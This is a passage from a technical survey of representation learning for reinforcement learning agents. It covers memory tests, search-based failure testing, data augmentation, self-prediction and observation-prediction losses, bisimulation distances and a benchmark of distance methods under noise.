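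In a T-maze, the discrepancy grew as the researchers made the observations more ambiguous. On several small tasks, they first adjusted a memory to reduce the discrepancy and then trained a policy that used the memory, which improved the return. On four large tasks, including Battleship and a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, they gave a recurrent PPO agent two value estimates with different λ and penalised the difference between them. This agent did better than ordinary recurrent PPO on all four. These results are good evidence that the discrepancy is useful for training, but the researchers didn't measure how reliably it detects lost information in large trained networks.

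The test misses some cases where the agent needs memory. In the Parity Check task, the agent sees two colours one after the other, and the correct turn depends on whether they match, so it needs to remember the first. But under any policy without memory, the average return from every observation is zero, so both estimates are zero and the test finds no discrepancy. Adding a single bit of memory with random update rules almost always revealed one, so a test that finds no discrepancy is worth repeating with such a bit added.

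The test can also give a false alarm if the two value estimates have not converged, because the theory assumes that they have. To audit a trained agent, a designer can freeze its encoder and policy and train two new value estimates until they stop changing. Even then, value networks that are too small to fit well can disagree for reasons unrelated to memory.

An agent may do well on a memory task for reasons other than memory, so a high score can be weaker evidence of memory than it seems. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* therefore selects tasks where agents improve by coping with hidden information.

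### Searching for failures

Random samples rarely contain rare failures, but an optimiser can look for them. In search-based testing, one of the methods that Gross and colleagues support, a program uses the results of earlier runs to choose the starting conditions for the next ones. In a small task, the designer can test every history instead. The corridor with twenty irrelevant details has 8.4 million histories at the junction. A computer that checks 10,000 per second can test them all in 14 minutes, which leaves no uncertainty about those details.

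In a game, a trained opponent can carry out the search. Measuring exploitability exactly requires computing the best counter-strategy, called the best response, which means going through the whole game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, instead train an opponent by search and reinforcement learning. Their results converged to the exact exploitability in small games, and in large games the opponent learned to exploit even an agent trained with AlphaZero, a strong self-play method.

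Any opponent that wins gives a lower limit on exploitability, since the best response does at least as well, but an opponent's failure to win doesn't rule out a stronger attack. KataGo, for example, rarely lost to the attacks it had trained against, but newly trained adversaries still beat it.

A search looks for unusual cases, so it can't estimate how often failures occur in normal use and doesn't replace the random audit. If a search finds no failures, the designer can run the same search on a network with a known fault, such as one trained to follow the wall colour. If it misses that fault, then finding nothing in the original network is weak evidence that the network has no faults.

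## Changing what a network groups

If tests show that the agent in the corridor reacts to the wall colour, the designer can remove that colour from its input. Two histories that differ only in wall colour then produce the same internal vector, whatever the network's weights are. This exactly fixes the network's failure to merge such histories, which no training method does. It also helps when the network has grouped histories by the wrong feature. If the wall colour always matched the arrow in training, an agent that can't see the colour has to learn from the arrow.

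The merge becomes a mistake if the colour ever matters. Suppose the designer later reverses the rule in green corridors, so that the arrow points away from the prize. An agent that sees both the arrow and the colour can still earn 5.5 on average, but one that sees only the arrow can't earn more than 2.75, however long it trains.

Removal also requires the variable to be a separate input. In a camera image, the wall colour affects thousands of pixels, and converting the image to grey would hide the colour of traffic lights too. (A learned input mask leaves the choice of inputs to training but has the same limitation.)

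Data augmentation suits images better. The designer trains the network on altered copies of its observations, on the assumption that the alteration f doesn't change any value:

Q(h, a) = Q(f(h), a)

Echchahed and Castro distinguish an implicit version, which only adds the altered copies to the training data, from an explicit one, which also penalises any difference between the network's outputs for a copy and its original. In the corridor, the designer could randomly recolour the walls in the recorded histories and leave the arrows and rewards unchanged. This encourages the network to group histories that differ only in wall colour, and it removes any chance correlation between wall colour and the arrow. Unsuitable alterations can hide features that matter, and strong alterations can make the value estimates noisy.

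### Predicting the next observation

A designer who doesn't know which variables matter can add an auxiliary loss. This is the error of an extra prediction that the network makes from its internal vector. Training minimises

L = L_RL + λ L_aux

where L_RL is the agent's usual loss and λ sets the weight of the extra one. The encoder now has to serve both. Echchahed and Castro note that there is no general guarantee that the extra prediction helps with the main task, and that λ needs tuning.

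One option is to train the network to predict the next observation. This addresses too much merging, because the prediction error trains the encoder to keep information even when rewards are rare. But the encoder also learns to keep distractors. If the wall colours are again coded as +1 and −1, an encoder that has dropped the colour by halfway down the corridor can do no better than predict 0 for the next cell, which gives a squared error of 1. An encoder that has kept the colour can reach an error of 0, so training favours keeping the colour in the internal vector.

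The same loss does not train the network to remember the arrow, because the arrow appears only on the sign and no later observation depends on it. Only the reward trains the network to remember it. Used alone, this loss would therefore produce the wrong kind of grouping, keeping the colours separate but merging the arrows.

Keeping distractors uses up the encoder's capacity. With the twenty irrelevant details added to the corridor, all visible along the way, the encoder has to store 23 bits at the junction instead of the 2 that Q* needs. If it can't store that many, it may lose the arrow or the prize. Distractors often fill most of an image. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) used 14 simulated control tasks in which the irrelevant background filled 92.6% to 99.7% of the pixels. A loss that averages the error over all pixels would mostly measure how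 well the network predicts the background.

The stored colour becomes useful if the task changes. When the designer reverses the rule in green corridors, an encoder trained to predict observations already separates the colours, so the agent only has to retrain the layers after the encoder to earn 5.5 again. An encoder that has merged the colours must first learn to separate them.

### Predicting the next internal vector

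The network can instead predict its own next internal vector, which is called self-prediction. Ni and colleagues reduced this to a minimal algorithm that adds one loss to any method for learning values:

L = L_RL + λ ‖g(φ(h), a) − φ̄(h′)‖²

Here g is a small network that predicts the next vector from the current one and the action. The target encoder φ̄ is either an exact copy of φ or a slowly moving average of φ's past weights. Each update treats the target as a constant and changes only φ and g. The algorithm needs no separate loss for rewards, because the Bellman equation relates rewards to the other two predictions.

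A small example shows why the target has to stay fixed during an update. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, w times the state of a lamp (+1 for on, −1 for off), and the lamp has a 75% chance of keeping its state from one step to the next. The best prediction of the next number is half the current one, and the average squared error is 0.75w².

If gradient descent can also change the target, it can reduce this error just by shrinking w. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 0.85, so only 4% of w is left after 20 updates. The vectors of all histories become almost identical, a failure called collapse. If the update treats the target as a constant, shrinking w no longer reduces the error, and the gradient for w is 0.

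Ni and colleagues proved a more general version for linear encoders, assuming very small steps and a predictor that always fits as well as it can. Under these assumptions, the inner products between the encoder's weight vectors keep their initial values, so directions that start independent stay independent. In simulated robots with 50-dimensional encoders, the rank of the internal vectors fell sharply when the target could change during the update, and returns also fell.

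An encoder that avoids collapse can still keep the wrong features. Suppose the single output is now w₁·colour + w₂·lamp, where the wall colour stays the same and the lamp changes at random at every step. The predictor fits a compromise between the two. Training with a fixed target then raises w₁ and lowers w₂, while w₁² + w₂² stays constant. If both weights start at 1, w₁ approaches 1.41 and w₂ approaches 0. In this example, self-prediction removes the lamp but keeps the wall colour, which is also a distractor. The wall colour is as predictable as the arrow, so only the value loss can favour the arrow.

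Ni and colleagues compared three agents that differed only in the extra loss: none, self-prediction, or predicting the next observation. They first added between 16 and 256 random numbers, called distractors, to the inputs of simulated robots. As the number of distractors grew, the agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than those that predicted their own vectors. Surprisingly, agents with no extra loss did worse than both, although they never had to predict a distractor. Rewards alone were apparently too weak a signal for the agents to learn to filter out the noise. With 128 distractors, all methods did badly on a four-legged robot.

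The second test used 20 small grid worlds in which the agent saw only its surroundings and received a reward only for completing the task. Self-prediction clearly improved on a recurrent agent with no extra loss, but predicting observations worked better. The observations contained no added noise, so an agent had little to gain from ignoring any of them. Training everything together worked at least as well as training the encoder on rewards and predictions separately. Ni and colleagues recommend self-prediction for noisy tasks and predicting observations when rewards are rare. They didn't test either on camera images.

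*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that self-prediction was crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and advises practitioners to test it on their own task. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) combines self-prediction with predicting observations and short-term values. It places a small adapter before the self-prediction target so that the self-prediction loss constrains the shared vector less.

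### Limiting what the encoder can store

An encoder keeps storing a persistent distractor unless something penalizes storing it. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines a test for lost information with a limit on storage. The method trains two predictors of the encoder's next internal vector. One takes the current vector and the action as input, and the other takes the whole history. If the second predicts better, the encoder has dropped something that its next vector depends on, and training pushes it to keep that information. Suppose an encoder drops the arrow from its vector in the last corridor cell but reads it from the history again at the junction. The first predictor can only assign equal probability to the two equally likely arrows, so it does worse than the second by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A further loss trains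 the vector to predict the reward.

This part addresses too much merging. Freed and colleagues point out that it doesn't remove distractors, because an encoder that stores the entire history also has no gap. They therefore give every vector the same length and add a little random noise, which limits how much information each vector can carry.

On a set of control tasks with strong visual distractions, their method had the highest average return of those compared. On robot manipulation in realistic indoor scenes, it showed no significant difference from DreamerV3, a leading method that reconstructs its observations, but used less than a third as many parameters. It also worked on a simulated swimmer with 100 links and 401 input numbers, where image augmentation isn't possible.

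*Dueling World Models* (2026) leaves the distractors in the vector, so the information is still available for a later task. But its predictor has a separate part for the effects of the agent's action, and that part can't represent changes that happen regardless of what the agent does.

### Predicting actions and recognising successors

Before an agent has found any reward, no value loss constrains self-prediction. In *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) train an encoder without using rewards or predicting observations. They aim for Markov groups, meaning that earlier groups add nothing to what the current group reveals about the underlying state.

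The first of the two losses trains a model to predict the action from the internal vectors before and after it. This favours features the agent can change, such as its position. The wall colour stays the same whatever the agent does, so encoding it doesn't help reduce this loss.

But predicting the action can be easy even when the encoder has merged states it should have kept separate. Allen and colleagues give an example with two outer states and a middle group that contains two states. The action "enter" takes the agent from an outer state into the middle group, and repeating it keeps the agent there. The action "leave" returns the agent to the outer state it came from. Every move into the middle must have been "enter" and every move out must have been "leave", so the prediction loss is 0. Yet the two merged states have different futures, so the agent can't tell from the middle group alone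 where "leave" will lead. It may have to remember, for any number of steps, which outer state it came from.

The second loss catches this mistake. It trains a classifier to tell real pairs of successive observations from false ones, which the program makes by shuffling the successors. If the encoder separates the two middle states, the classifier can rule out a return to the wrong outer state. If the encoder merges them, the classifier can't do this, and its error is higher. The theoretical condition behind this loss is

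P(z′ | z) / P(z′) = P(x′ | z) / P(x′)

where x′ is the next observation and z′ its internal vector. Knowing the current vector z must make the next vector more or less likely by the same factor as the next observation itself. Together with a matching condition on the predicted actions, this is sufficient for the groups to be Markov.

In the corridor, the second loss makes the encoder represent the wall colour again. A real successor always has the same colour, but a shuffled one has the other colour half the time, so a classifier using colour alone is right 75% of the time instead of 50%. Like a loss for predicting observations, this one mainly prevents the encoder from merging too many histories, and it may keep distractors. The theory assumes that each observation reveals the underlying state, which isn't true at the junction. Neither loss trains the encoder to retain the arrow.

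Allen and colleagues first tested the method on noisy images of a 6 × 6 grid. They trained the encoder on random movements without rewards, froze it, and gave its output to a deep Q-network. The agent learned as well as one that received the true coordinates, and better than agents whose encoders had learned to predict or reconstruct the images. An encoder trained only to predict actions, without the second loss, worked equally well here, so the argument for the second loss depends on the counterexample. In simulated control tasks, adding both losses and a smoothness penalty to an agent that used data augmentation sped up learning on four tasks and slowed it on one.

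Predicting the action also teaches the encoder less as the policy becomes more predictable. If the agent always takes the same action in a given group, the model can predict the action from the first vector alone. The loss is therefore most useful early in training, while the agent still explores.

### Turning differences in behaviour into distances

Behavioural distance losses specify how far apart the encoder should place any two histories. The standard distance, the bisimulation metric, is

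d(h₁, h₂) = max over a of [ |R(h₁, a) − R(h₂, a)| + γ W(h₁, h₂, a) ]

R is the expected reward, and W is the average distance between the possible next histories when they are paired to make that average as small as possible. So two histories are far apart if some action leads to different rewards, now or later.

At the junction, two histories that differ only in wall colour have a distance of 0. Two left-arrow histories with prizes of 10 and 1 have a distance of 9, because turning left pays 10 in one and 1 in the other. Opposite arrows with prizes of 10 have a distance of 10. Since γ is 1 and the agent can only walk on, the same distances apply earlier in the corridor. An encoder that matched them would merge the colours and keep both the arrow and the prize, so in principle this loss addresses too little and too much merging at once. The distance also limits how much the best values of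 two histories can differ:

|V*(h₁) − V*(h₂)| ≤ d(h₁, h₂)

Training adjusts the encoder so that the distance between the vectors of two recorded histories matches the target. The target includes the encoder's own distance for the next step, so this is another form of bootstrapping. Before the agent has found any reward, all the reward differences are 0, so a distance of 0 between all histories fits the targets perfectly, and the encoder may merge all histories. Echchahed and Castro report this collapse when rewards are rare, and also the opposite problem, where the vectors keep growing.

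Comparing histories under every action is also impractical when there are infinitely many actions, so most methods compare only the rewards that the current policy receives. This can merge histories that need different actions. Once the agent always follows the arrow, such a distance, like a critic, no longer separates opposite arrows with equal prizes, so an actor that shares the encoder lacks the information to choose the correct turn.

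Luo and colleagues point out that such a distance can also fail to merge histories that differ only in noise. If two actions are equally good in the long run, a policy may choose between them based on the noise. The immediate rewards can then differ, which separates the histories even though they are equivalent for the task. MICo, one of the methods they tested, compares randomly sampled next steps instead of searching for the best pairing. A history whose next step gives a reward of either 0 or 10 with equal probability then has a distance of 5 from itself, because two independent samples differ by 10 half the time.

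### Five distance methods under noise

Luo and colleagues tested whether these losses help in practice. They compared five distance methods (DBC, DBC-normed, MICo, RAP and SimSR) with two simpler agents. One was SAC with no extra loss, and the other was DeepMDP, here a version of SAC that also predicts rewards and its own next vector.

The study covered 370 combinations of task and noise in simulated control:

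| Input | Noise | Combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| state variables | random numbers as extra inputs, in 10 versions | 20 tasks × 10 = 200 |
| state variables | random numbers mixed linearly with the relevant inputs | 6 tasks × 5 = 30 |
| images | clean, photo, video or random backgrounds, the same kind in training and testing | 14 tasks × 6 = 84 |
| images | photo or video backgrounds, new ones in testing | 14 tasks × 4 = 56 |

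Besides returns, they measured how well each encoder ignored the noise. For each observation, they sampled 16 others with the same relevant state but different noise, and 16 at random from the agent's experience. If Pos is the average distance between internal vectors in the first case and Neg in the second, the denoising factor is

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

For example, average distances of 0.5 and 2 give a factor of (2 − 0.5)/(2 + 0.5) = 0.6. It is 1 if changing the noise never changes the vector, and 0 if changing the noise moves the vector as much as switching to a random observation. A high value doesn't show that the encoder has kept everything it needs. In the corridor, an encoder that kept the prize and dropped the arrow would also score 1.

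SimSR earned the highest returns on most tasks with state variables, and RAP on most tasks with images. However, RAP's published settings, which the study used, almost switch off its distance loss. DBC, a common baseline in earlier papers, consistently did worst. The two simpler agents did well on both kinds of input, although earlier papers had often overlooked them.

Much of SimSR's advantage came from two other ingredients. It uses self-prediction, and its results dropped sharply without it. It also normalises its internal vectors to a fixed length. Luo and colleagues therefore gave the encoders of all the methods layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each vector so that its entries have a standard mean and spread. The table averages their results over six tasks with 32 strong noise inputs, where the highest possible return is 1,000:

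| Method | Extra losses | Return without layer normalisation | Return with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC | none | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | rewards, self-prediction | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | distance, rewards, self-prediction | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | distance, rewards, self-prediction | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | distance | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | distance, rewards, self-prediction | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | distance, self-prediction | 776 | 772 |

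With layer normalisation, DeepMDP matched SimSR without a distance loss. DBC, which is essentially DeepMDP with a distance loss added, scored less than half as much.

To isolate the effect of the distance loss, the team trained a second encoder on data from a SAC agent that never used this encoder. Distance losses alone filtered out some noise, but less than self-prediction alone. Adding a distance loss to self-prediction generally didn't raise the denoising factor. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because every encoder learned from the same kind of agent. However, the experiment measures only whether the encoder ignores noise, and all the tasks involve controlling simulated bodies.

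The results also weaken earlier evidence for distance losses. Most previous papers had tested them on grey video backgrounds, which proved barely harder than clean ones. Even plain SAC lost little reward when the grey videos were new. Colour videos were harder to generalise to, and all methods had trouble with new photos, since a still background gives the network little variety to learn from. When noise was mixed with the relevant inputs, every method did worse as the noise grew, though DeepMDP and SimSR declined less than the others. Removing inputs by hand wouldn't work there either, because every input contains some of the relevant state.

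The extra losses also make training updates slower. With state variables as input, an update took 1.42 times as long for DeepMDP as for SAC, 1.68 times as long for SimSR and 2.08 times as long for RAP.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what the tests have shown and on what the designer knows about the task:

| Problem | What to try first | When it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the network reacts to a known distractor | remove the input, or vary it through augmentation | the variable matters later |
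| it reacts to many noisy inputs | self-prediction with normalised vectors | the distractors persist from step to step |
| it keeps persistent distractors | a limit on what the encoder can store | the limit is too tight, or the task changes |
| it merges too much because rewards are rare | predicting the next observation | distractors fill most of the observation |
| it has to learn before there are any rewards | predicting actions and recognising successors | the latest observation doesn't reveal the state |
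| it relies on a coincidence | more varied training | the variation never breaks the coincidence |
| updates spread too little between similar histories | copying the outputs into a fresh network | the original's outputs are wrong |

A designer can sensibly start with an ordinary agent with layer normalisation, then try the same agent with self-prediction. A distance loss is worth its extra computation only if it improves on both. If the agent may later face other tasks, the designer should let the encoder keep some distractors rather than remove inputs that could become relevant.

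None of these losses can recover information that never reaches the encoder. If the agent's memory is too short to retain the arrow until the agent reaches the junction, the designer has to extend the memory before changing the loss.
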